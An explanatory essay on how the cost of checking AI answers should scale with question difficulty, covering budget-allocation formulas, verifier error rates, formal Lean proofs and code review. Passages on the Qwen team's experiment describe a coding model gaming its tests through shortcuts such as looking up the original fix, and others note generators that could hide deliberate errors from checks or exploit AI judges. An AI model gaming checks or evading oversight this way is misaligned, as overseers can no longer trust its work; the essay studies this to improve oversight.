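# Should the Cost of Checking an AI Answer Scale with How Hard the Question Is?

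## What checking costs and what makes a question hard

People who rely on AI systems need to tell good answers from bad ones, and every way of doing so takes time or money. An expert can read the answer, a program can test it, or a second AI model can check it for mistakes. Researchers call the search for methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable and more numerous *scalable oversight*. Much of this research examines whether overseers can judge such systems at all. Overseers also have to decide which answers to check thoroughly, because they can't do that for all of them. The natural choice is the answers to hard questions, but "hard" has at least five meanings.

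Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for the last day to register and gets a one-line answer. A software engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs with little supervision, for a new feature and gets a thousand lines of code. Anyone can check the date on the election office's website in a minute or two, but an experienced colleague might need most of a day to read the code properly. If checking effort should be proportional to the size of the answer, nearly all of it should go to the code.

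Yet the date still needs checking. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of AI answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Short pieces of code can do similar damage. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announces a tool that sends a team of AI agents through each proposed code change. The announcement describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's authentication, the part that establishes who a user is. The engineer admitted afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. Reviews take about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. Large or complex changes get more agents and trivial ones get a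 light pass, which the one-line change would also have received if judged by size alone.

### What a check uses up

Checking an answer takes experts' time, model tokens, money and elapsed time. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Providers charge a posted price per token, so token counts can be converted into money.

Expert time is harder to price. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, multiplies an expert's working time by the median hourly wage of the occupation. The method comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. When an expert works with an AI, the recorded time includes prompting, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting for output. This convention is sensible, but using a median wage treats checkers as always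 available to hire. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checkers are becoming the scarce input. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls with computing power, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time and on how long real-world feedback takes. They also expect the supply of qualified checkers to shrink, because people become experts by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. They warn that using AI checkers instead can create false confidence, since a model may share the blind spots of the model it checks.

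Code review is already under some strain. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of code changes by AI agents get no review comments, compared with 37.9% of changes by humans. A missing comment may only mean that the reviewer had no objections. But the average project merges 34.5% of its agent-written changes and 30.5% of its human-written ones without any human review.

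Delay needs to be measured separately from effort, because a code change can wait a week for a ten-minute review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measures the effort of reviewing a pull request (a proposed code change) by the number of comments and reviews. That number rises with the size of the change more reliably than the waiting time does.

The *generator* is the AI model that produced the answer. The *checker*, which papers often call a "verifier", is whatever judges the answer, whether a person, another model or a test program. An *oracle* is an expensive check whose verdict counts as correct, such as an expert's considered judgment or comparison with a known right answer. The *oversight budget* is all the human time, computation and money available for checking. A *false accept* occurs when a checker lets through a wrong or harmful answer,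 and a *false reject* occurs when it refuses or flags a good one.

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) define two error rates for a system that can either trust a cheap check or call an oracle. The false-accept rate is the share of all wrong answers that the system accepts without calling the oracle. The false-reject rate is the share of all good answers that it rejects without calling the oracle. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a cheap check accepts every good answer and 10 of the wrong ones. Its false-accept rate is 20%, although only about 1% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Kiyani and colleagues measure cost by how often the system calls the oracle. This measure treats all calls as equally expensive, so it does not reflect the added cost when a hard question makes the call itself more expensive.

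What counts as an oracle depends on who is asking. Coding benchmarks usually treat a set of automated tests as one. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR instead asked the software's maintainers to judge AI-written changes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Measured against the maintainers' judgments, the tests took little effort to run but produced many false accepts. That half is a share of accepted answers, not of bad ones, so it is not a false-accept rate in the sense above. METR adds that the models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback.

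### Five meanings of "hard"

A question may be hard to solve, hard to check, long, likely to be answered wrongly, or damaging to get wrong. People confuse these properties because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

The gap between the work of solving a problem and the work of checking the answer is widest in cryptography. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used the AI model Claude to split RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, into two factors. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, prints the two factors, and anyone can confirm them with one multiplication. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples ranging from answers that are easier to check than to produce to answers that are harder to check. A finished sudoku is far quicker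 to check than to solve. The sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to compute. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

How hard an answer is to check also depends on what the checker has available. Wei points out that an answer key makes any competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases save a programmer from reading through code. Somebody has to prepare these aids, but they can be reused for every later answer. Whoever produces the answer can also make it easier to check. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written code changes. They distinguish correctness from what they call reviewability. A correct change may be hard to review if it arrives without a rationale,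 test evidence or an owner who will answer questions, because the reviewer then has to do the missing work. An unfinished change may be easy to review if its purpose and risks are clearly stated.

One of Wei's examples seems to understate how hard checking can be. He says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, though building it takes a team years. A layperson can see whether the photographs load, but checking whether the same site stores passwords safely is much harder.

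One widely used yardstick treats difficulty as length. METR rates a task by the time a human expert would need for it, as *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains. Adding 900-digit numbers by hand is long in this sense, but no single column of the sum is difficult. Longer work also tends to contain more errors, but not necessarily more per line. Anthropic's review tool reports issues in 84% of code changes of over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. These averages imply fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. A reviewer with time for a fixed number of lines might therefore find more by reading small changes. However, these are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they count only the issues the tool found, so bugs it missed in the long changes would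 narrow the gap or reverse it.

Models also tend to get some questions wrong even though the answers are easy to look up. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a benchmark of short factual questions meant to test what a model remembers. Scores differ among models that answer from memory but become nearly perfect once the models can use tools. The chance of error depends on both the question and the generator. Gardner found that on the same kind of voting question, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. The experiments in *Variation in Verification* (2025) therefore vary problem difficulty, generator ability and checker ability separately.

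The harm a mistake does doesn't depend on how hard the question is or what it takes to check the answer. A wrong answer to a trivia question usually harms nobody. The line of code that would have locked users out was short, and its fault was obvious once somebody pointed it out.

Length is the only one of the five that is visible before anyone has done any work, which is probably why so many review systems rely on it. The chance of error has to be estimated, and the stakes depend on what the user means to do with the answer, which the checker may never learn.

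### A budget for every action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research imagines AI systems that take a great many actions. Humans could understand any one of these actions if they investigated it for long enough, but they can't pay for a long investigation of each. Overseers therefore have to set a budget per action, and a larger budget lets them notice subtler problems. Shlegeris considers this case more central to scalable oversight than the one descriptions often start from, an AI so advanced that people could never understand what it does.

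A hypothetical team with 100 reviewer-hours a week and 10,000 actions to cover has an average of 36 seconds for each. At that pace, reviewers would miss a security hole that takes two hours to find, although any of them could find it given the time. The team doesn't have to give every action the same time, though, and there is a formula for dividing the hours unevenly.

Shlegeris grants that some actions could be so subtle that checking one would use up an AI project's whole budget. For those, there is no practical difference between "we cannot afford to understand it" and "we could never understand it." But no project will budget anywhere near its total funds for checking a single action. He also thinks that much of the danger comes from early transformative models, which would not be that much smarter than humans. He finds it implausible that a harmful action by such a model would go undetected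 if the project spent its whole budget checking it, but very plausible that it would go undetected by a check the project can afford.

A commenter on the post asked what it means to understand a single action, such as one left turn in a maze, apart from the plan it belongs to. The reply was that overseers need to know how good the proposed action is, not which action is best. For a code change, this means understanding the relevant parts of the code base, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change. Much of that work is the same for one line as for fifty, so a shorter change does not take proportionally less work to check.

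Shlegeris offers an argument rather than measurements, and he asks for research on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources devoted to it. The right budget may also change if larger models learn more from each example, in which case developers might do best to buy far fewer labels (the verdicts a check supplies for training) and pay much more for each.

He also distinguishes two ways good checks can fall short. Throughput is too low when a fixed budget doesn't yield enough verdicts. Latency is too high when verdicts arrive too late, as when agents sit idle waiting for approval of a risky action, or a model in training has already changed by the time feedback on its behavior arrives. Adding reviewers raises throughput, but it does little to speed up a review that one person must carry out from start to finish, and nothing to speed up the bison diet case, where the delay comes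 from waiting on events in the world.

### Absolute cost and share of the work

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt gives two reasons why AI systems now use much more computation per task. First, models complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if humans did them. Second, a model may spend more on computation as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. A person who takes on a job twice as long costs twice as much at the same hourly rate, but is no less efficient. Only a rise in the fraction brings AI work closer to the point where hiring a human is cheaper. Greenblatt expects each model's cost to rise in proportion to the human cost up to some task length, after which each further gain takes more and more extra computation. His graphs illustrate this with made-up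 data. He suspects, but doesn't claim to have shown, that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost.

The same confusion can arise with checking time. Suppose a check takes 6 minutes on a one-hour task and 60 minutes on a ten-hour task. Checking time has risen tenfold but is still 10% of the task time, because there was more to check. If the longer task instead needs five hours of checking, the share has risen from 10% to 50%, and checking has become harder in a way that the task's size doesn't explain.

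Checking time should be reported both in hours and as a share of the whole job. The hours show whether reviewers will run out of time, and the share shows whether the AI still saves work. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) gives both figures for repairs, which are related to checking. AI-written changes that passed the human-written tests would have needed another 26 minutes of work on average before a project could accept them. That may sound minor, but it is about a third of the 1.3 hours the original maintainers spent on the same tasks. METR calls these estimates very rough.

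The share also needs a stated denominator. Half an hour of expert checking is about 6% of a job that would take a human eight hours. If the expert costs $100 an hour and the AI did the job for $2, the same half hour costs 25 times as much as the AI's work. That multiple will keep growing as models get cheaper, even if checks take no longer. The human cost of the work, which Greenblatt uses, is the more stable denominator.

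### Three competing answers

Researchers and practitioners give three answers to whether the cost of checking should rise with difficulty. Some say it should, because harder questions produce more mistakes and subtler ones, so each answer takes more of the checker's time. Others hold that a good protocol can keep the cost nearly flat. In debate, for instance, two AI models argue against each other and a human rules on only a small part of the dispute. Still others would spend time and money where a check has the largest expected benefit, rather than where the question is hardest. They might check a hard question or an easy one with a lot at stake, but rarely one where no check within the budget can tell a good answer from a bad one.

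## How to divide a fixed checking budget

If a team divides its checking time by expected benefit, the last minute on each answer it checks should prevent the same expected loss. Suppose another minute on answer A would prevent three minutes' worth of damage, while the last minute on answer B prevented only one. Moving that minute from B to A would prevent two more minutes' worth of damage. The team can keep moving minutes this way until no move helps. Some answers will get no checking, because even their first minute would do more good on another answer.

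Koopman (1957) treated the same problem in military search, where planners have limited hours to find a target that could be in any of several areas. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, works through a case with two hours of searching and four equal areas that have a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of containing the target. Splitting the time evenly finds the target 39.4% of the time, and spending both hours on the most likely area finds it 34.6% of the time. The best plan is to spend about an hour in the first area, 42 minutes in the second, 18 minutes in the third and none in the fourth, which raises the chance of finding the target to 45.5%.

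### The rule and a worked example

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss if a wrong answer gets through, and c the time spent checking. Both L and c are in minutes of a reviewer's time. If the answer is wrong, the check catches the error with probability 1 − exp(−kc), where k measures how productive checking is. With k = 0.5, one minute catches 39% of errors, two minutes 63% and ten minutes 99%. Braga derives this curve for a searcher who moves at random and so is equally likely to find a still-hidden target in each further period of searching. For a reviewer, this means each minute catches the same share of the errors that earlier minutes missed.

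The check prevents an expected loss of pL(1 − exp(−kc)), and one more minute prevents a further pLk × exp(−kc). Setting that equal to the one minute it costs gives the best spend:

c = (1/k) ln(pLk)

If pLk is 1 or less, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, so the best checking time is zero. The table gives the best checking time, in minutes, for three invented questions at three levels of loss.

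| Question | p | k | L = 20 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Very hard | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 195 |

When a mistake wastes 100 minutes, checking time should rise with difficulty and then fall to zero. The answer to the very hard question is the most likely to be wrong, but a minute of checking catches only 1% of its errors and so prevents about 0.7 minutes of loss. At L = 1,000, the same minute prevents about 7 minutes of loss, and the reviewer should keep checking for more than three hours. Checking this answer becomes worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about 143 minutes. Higher stakes alone can therefore move a question from the bottom of the list to the top.

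Economists found a similar pattern in computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect information that an attacker might steal or damage. As the chance that an attack would succeed goes up, the best amount to spend keeps rising under one assumption about how well protection works, but rises and then falls under another. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, the company should spend nothing if that chance is below about 10% or above about 70%. Under both assumptions, the best amount stays below 37% of the expected loss. The checking rule has the same ceiling, because c divided by pL equals ln(pLk)/(pLk), which never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. If an unchecked answer carries an expected loss of 100 minutes, 50 minutes of checking is too much, whatever k is.

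In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide repeated attempts among problems, a task that differs from checking answers but has much the same mathematics. The best published rule that gives harder problems more attempts captured at least half of the possible gain on problem sets that a model mostly solved. On sets that the model mostly failed, the rule captured at most 13%, even when given the true success rates. Giving harder questions more of the budget is a good rule as long as the model can solve most of the questions.

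Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the logarithmic rule for people who check AI drafts and concludes from it that, after the best amount of checking, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is 1/(kL), which does not depend on p. (Lijo also subtracts the cost of repairing an error from L.) For the medium question at L = 100, this chance is 2% whether the generator was initially wrong 30% of the time or 10%. A better generator saves checking time, but users see no fewer errors until it is good enough to go unchecked.

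### A price for scarce time

The formula above counts a minute of checking as a loss of exactly one minute. A team with fixed hours needs to count it as a larger loss, because a minute spent on one answer is unavailable for the others. Economists call this larger value a shadow price. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one to divide computation among questions, because applying the same price to every question lets a planner work out each question's share separately. With a shadow price of λ, the rule becomes c = (1/k) ln(pLk/λ), and the planner raises λ until the total checking time fits the budget.

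At L = 1,000, the three questions in the table warrant 208 minutes of checking in total. If the team has only 50 minutes, the easy, medium and very hard questions get 1.5, 7.0 and 41.6 minutes, and checking stops on each when another minute would prevent a loss of less than 4.6. If the team has only 7 minutes, that cutoff rises to 7.4. The first minute on the very hard question would prevent a loss of only about 7, so it gets none, while the easy question gets about one minute and the medium one about six. Whether a hard question is worth checking therefore depends partly on which other questions need checking.

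*Queue & AI* (2026) models the delays that review causes. Each minute of review delays every task behind it, so each minute causes more total delay when the queue is longer, and reviewers become more selective. Reviewers who can't be selective have to hurry. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions leave examiners with fewer hours per application. Those examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and their patents were less likely to be valid.

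### When checking is not worth its price

An answer can still be risky when the best amount of checking time is zero. At L = 100, the very hard answer carries an expected loss of 70 minutes, and checking is a poor way to reduce it. The team could withhold the answer. It has a 30% chance of being right, so releasing it unchecked makes sense only if a correct answer is worth more than about 233 minutes. The team could also ask for something simpler, such as a small code change with tests instead of a redesign, which would be less likely to be wrong and easier to check.

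Or it could look for a method that raises k. If a new tool raised k from 0.01 to 0.1, the best checking time for the very hard answer would rise from zero to 19.5 minutes and the expected loss would fall from 70 minutes to 10, a net saving of about 40 minutes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an improvement of this kind in OpenAI's automated code reviewer. The reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole code base and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. But in *BudgetVerify*, where each answer to a financial question gets no check, a light one or a heavy one, Jenq and Shen (2026) found some errors that neither check could fix.

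Often a team can't choose how many minutes to spend on an item, only whether to give it a review of fixed length. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a condition for when such a review is worth doing. If the review takes c minutes and leaves a share r of the reviewed items wrong, it is worth doing only when p, the chance of error, is greater than r + c/L, where L is the loss from a mistake, measured in minutes. A two-minute review that leaves 3% of items wrong is worth doing above a 5% chance of error when L is 100, and above 3.2% when L is 1,000. If r + c/L is 1 or more, the review is never worth doing. A system that uses the same confidence cut-off for every item will therefore review too many items where a mistake would do little harm, or too few where it would do a lot.

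### False alarms

Checkers also flag good answers, and somebody has to deal with each flag. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to make the comments that score highest on this formula:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the chance that the comment points to a real problem, and C(saved) is the loss the author avoids by fixing that problem. C(human verification) is the time the author spends checking the comment, whether or not it is right. P(incorrect) is the chance that the comment is wrong, and C(false alarm) is the further damage a wrong comment does, for instance by prompting a needless change.

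Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, verifying the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves an expected 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes. At 20% it loses 10 minutes, and the break-even point is a one-in-three chance. Even a correct comment can be not worth making, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook, an example from Trębacz and colleagues where C(saved) is close to zero. They chose to let their reviewer miss some real bugs to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy.

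False alarms weaken the case for checking most when questions are easy, because nearly every answer is good. Suppose a check flags 5% of good answers and each false alarm takes 10 minutes to resolve. For the easy question at L = 100, the best check saved only 0.31 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking. False alarms would add 0.49 minutes on average, so the team should skip the check. For the medium question, they would add 0.35 minutes, compared with a saving of 22.6.

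### Bad guesses, shared blind spots and disasters

In practice, p, k and L are all guesses. Lijo shows that guessing p too low does more harm than guessing it too high, and the same goes for L. If the true loss on the medium question is 100 and the team guesses 10, it checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 5.4 and ends up 13.4 minutes worse off on average. If it guesses 1,000, it checks for 10 minutes and ends up 2.8 minutes worse off.

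Lijo also tested how giving an AI reviewer the wrong error rate, p, affects its checking. The reviewer checked nine figures in a short business brief against company filings, and the true error rate was 30%. When Lijo gave the reviewer this rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo gave it 3% instead, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. A team also needs a lot of evidence to justify not checking at all. In Lijo's main example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, the team would need 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worth the time.

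A wrong k does the most damage on very hard questions, because their best checking time is so long. At L = 1,000, the rule allots 195 minutes to the very hard question. If k is really 0.001, the check prevents an expected loss of only 124, and the team would have done better to skip it.

Many systems estimate p from the model's own uncertainty, but the same level of uncertainty may correspond to a different p on different questions. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, sorted problems into four groups by expected checking cost and gave each group its own cut-off, instead of ranking all problems together as the usual method does. With a budget of 20% of that needed for full checking, this raised the share of checks that found an error by 5 to 15 percentage points on coding problems, but lowered it on mathematics problems by 7.6 points for one model and 1.6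 for another. A team should test such a correction on its own data before relying on it.

The detection curve is also a guess. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" elsewhere. It probably fits code review poorly. A reviewer who needs twenty minutes to understand a change before finding any problems gains almost nothing from a five-minute look, so the choice is between a full review and none.

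The curve also implies that enough checking will find any error, which is false when the checker can't detect some of the generator's errors. If the checker can't detect half of the errors on the medium question, the best checking time at L = 100 drops only from 5.4 minutes to 4.0, but the remaining expected loss rises from 2 minutes to 17. More of the same checking can't reverse that increase. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) reports that repeat checks by one model add much less new information than checks by a model from a different family. The rule also doesn't account for deliberate errors. A generator that learned which answers escape checking could put its bad work in those answers, and p would then depend on the checking plan.

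The rule works poorly for rare disasters because it relies on averages. Suppose 2% of answers contain a mistake that loses 100 minutes, and one in 10,000 causes a disaster that loses a million minutes. The ordinary mistakes add 2 minutes to the average loss per answer, and the disasters add 100. Yet about nine out of ten samples of 1,000 answers would contain no disaster, and a team that estimated L from such a sample would underestimate it by a factor of about fifty. Gordon and Loeb leave catastrophic losses out of their model for a different reason, which is that few people are indifferent between a small chance of ruin and a certain loss with the same expected value. For disasters, it is safer to set a maximum acceptable probability and check each answer until its risk is within that limit, regardless of the average loss.

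### The case for equal checking

With estimates this uncertain, a team might do better to spend the same time checking every answer. If it knows nothing that distinguishes one answer from another, the rule leads to equal shares anyway. Bae found that improving on equal shares requires fairly good information. On the hardest problem set, using past results from a related model raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%. Without such a record, no method did better than taking the unsolved problems in turn. The advantage of using predictions disappeared when the rank correlation between predicted and true success rates (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a useless one) fell to between 0.3 and 0.55. Difficulty ratings by strong AI models reached correlations of only 0.36 to 0.40 for the weakest models Bae tested.

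Experiments on checking itself give mixed results. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tests a method that learns where human checks are most useful. Compared with an even split, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels for the same accuracy in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer on real survey data. *JOVE* (2026), which divides a budget between doing the steps of a task and checking them, reports a clearer gain. Choosing checks by their cost and the information they provide gave 7.0 percentage points more accuracy than the best method that chose them at random.

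A team can also combine the two approaches, for example by dividing a quarter of its hours equally and the rest by the rule. Bae tried a similar mixture. On an easy problem set, relying entirely on another model's record solved 4.1 percentage points fewer problems than taking turns. Giving the record three-quarters of the weight removed that loss, and on a harder set it kept 2.4 of the 2.9 points gained by relying on the record entirely, although Bae chose this weight after seeing the results. In checking, the equal share also produces verdicts on answers that the rule would have skipped, and without those a team can't discover that its estimate of p was too low. But it does little for the hardest questions, since five minutes on the very hard answer in the table would catch fewer than 5% of its errors.

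## How checkers perform as questions get harder

Checking a finished sudoku takes the same work for a hard puzzle as for an easy one. The checker compares the grid with the printed clues and makes sure each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. If all AI answers were like this, a team could take on harder questions without spending more on checking. Formal proofs come close, but for most other answers the checker's error rates change with the question, the generator or both.

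### Proofs that a program can check

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that goes back to David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of formal statements ending with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from A and "A implies B". If each statement also records which earlier ones it uses, a program can check the list in one pass. The time this takes depends on the length of the proof, not on how hard the proof was to find. Interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover instead of reading the whole proof, can reduce the time further.

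Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs that a computer can check. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, OpenAI published a 57-page AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on November 24, 2026, after checking it with Lean. The conjecture is about how many edges one has to follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. Huiberts recounts its history in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough for a shape with n sides in d dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs 5% more. Researchers then asked whether any polynomial in n and d gives a limit that always holds, and they disagreed about the likely answer. OpenAI's proof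 shows that none does. The company hasn't disclosed how much computing time its model used, but that doesn't affect how long the proof takes to check.

Some disproofs are much shorter. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a polynomial mapping in three dimensions that disproves another famous conjecture and fits in a single social media post. Anyone who can do the algebra can confirm that the mapping's Jacobian determinant is always −2 and that it sends several points to the same place, a combination the conjecture ruled out. Both problems had gone unsolved for decades, but this disproof takes far less work to check than the other.

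After Lean has checked a proof, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A natural first attempt at a formal version is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Nobody could prove it, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A statement weaker than intended would be worse, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

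In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily trust its main result more than the check justifies.

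How long it takes to read a formal statement depends on the definitions behind it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a couple of lines to state, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved in Lean, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena does not name anyone who has carefully checked them all, and says the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.

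Very long proofs can also strain the computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. An ordinary machine ran out of memory while compiling it, and the job eventually required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Models that judge ordinary answers

Most AI answers come without a formal proof, so a checker has to judge the reasoning. *Variation in Verification* tests how well language models do this on 12 benchmarks, which contain 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that call for reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and each model both generated and checked answers.

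Each of the 15 models attempted every problem 64 times, and their average success rate on a problem was the measure of its difficulty. Each checker then judged eight answers per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible. The checker had no answer key and had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers as the problems got harder, in all three subjects and across model families. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend.

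Checkers seem to reject correct answers to hard problems mainly because they often solve the problem themselves and compare results. Their own solution is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and they then reject a correct answer that disagrees with it. The researchers found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejects on hard problems, though they relied on another language model to spot the mistakes.

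On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a checker worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer. When the generator's answer is wrong, it will match the checker's half the time, so the checker will catch only half of the wrong answers. Its average accuracy across correct and wrong answers will be 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Checkers scored below chance on the hardest ordinary-language questions.

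Unlike the other 15 checkers, the two that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer wrong answers as problems got harder. Leading models now routinely reason at length, so these two may be a better guide to current checkers than the rest, although two models from one family are limited evidence.

Using a stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where checking accuracy rose almost in line with the checker's own ability to solve problems. On harder mathematics problems, which the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored about 70% as checkers. When used to filter out wrong answers, GPT-4o did little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on either the easiest or the hardest problems. A team that can afford a strong checker for only some questions would do best to use it on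 those of medium difficulty.

A checker depends less on its own solution if it can look for evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) has a model check its own work on long computer tasks by testing claims against what it finds in the working environment. With each of two models, revising the work based on this evidence raised average scores by more than six points over a single attempt, even though the checker was no more capable than the generator.

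### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

The generator's ability affected error detection much more clearly than the problem's difficulty did. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics answers, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong or stop before reaching an answer. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result reads like a correct solution.

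This can cancel out much of the benefit of a better generator. If the weaker model is wrong on half of the problems and the stronger one on a fifth, then at those detection rates the checker would let through a wrong answer on 16% of problems with the weaker model and 17% with the stronger one. In the study, Gemma2-27B outscored Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points on one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. A cheaper generator with a good checker may therefore be nearly as useful as an expensive one.

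It also weakens Lijo's conclusion from the budget rule that a better generator saves checking time without letting more errors through. That holds only if k, the productivity of checking, stays the same. For the medium question in the earlier table, a missed error wastes 100 minutes. Suppose a better generator lowers the chance of error on that question from 30% to 10% but halves k from 0.5 to 0.25. The best checking time falls from 5.4 minutes to 3.7, but the chance that a wrong answer gets through doubles from 2% to 4%. The sum of checking time and expected loss rises slightly, from 7.4 minutes to 7.7.

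### Open-ended work

The problems in these experiments had known answers, but much real work does not. The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that, for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. The team develops Alibaba's Qwen models and needs checks that can supply rewards during training. It argues that every check only approximates what the user wanted, and that users often can't say what they wanted until they see a result that gets it wrong. Training then widens the gap, according to the team, because the generator learns to satisfy the check in ways the user wouldn't accept.

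The team says a good check must be cheap enough to run at scale, faithful to the user's intent and hard to game. Automated tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are cheap and more faithful, but a stronger generator can learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and hard to game, but there are never enough experts.

One experiment shows that a model can pass a simple check without doing what the check was meant to test. The team trained a coding model to pass automated tests and then measured it on three benchmarks of real software problems. On average, 28.57% of its attempts passed using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. The team then trained the model with a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalized such shortcuts. That share fell to 0.56%, and the share of attempts that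 passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures may overstate the improvement, since any shortcut the monitor missed would count as a clean pass. The team tries to limit this by reviewing new attempts during training and adding the tricks it finds to the monitor's list.

*The Verification Horizon* also found that many tasks that look hard are badly specified. Tasks the model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions, or tests that didn't match the instructions. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required a typo in the output. A team that checked its hardest questions the most would spend part of its budget on tasks like these, which it should be rewriting instead. An AI judge could usually tell when instructions were unclear, but was less reliable at telling whether the tests matched them. Checking that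 match is much the same problem as deciding whether a Lean statement expresses the intended theorem.

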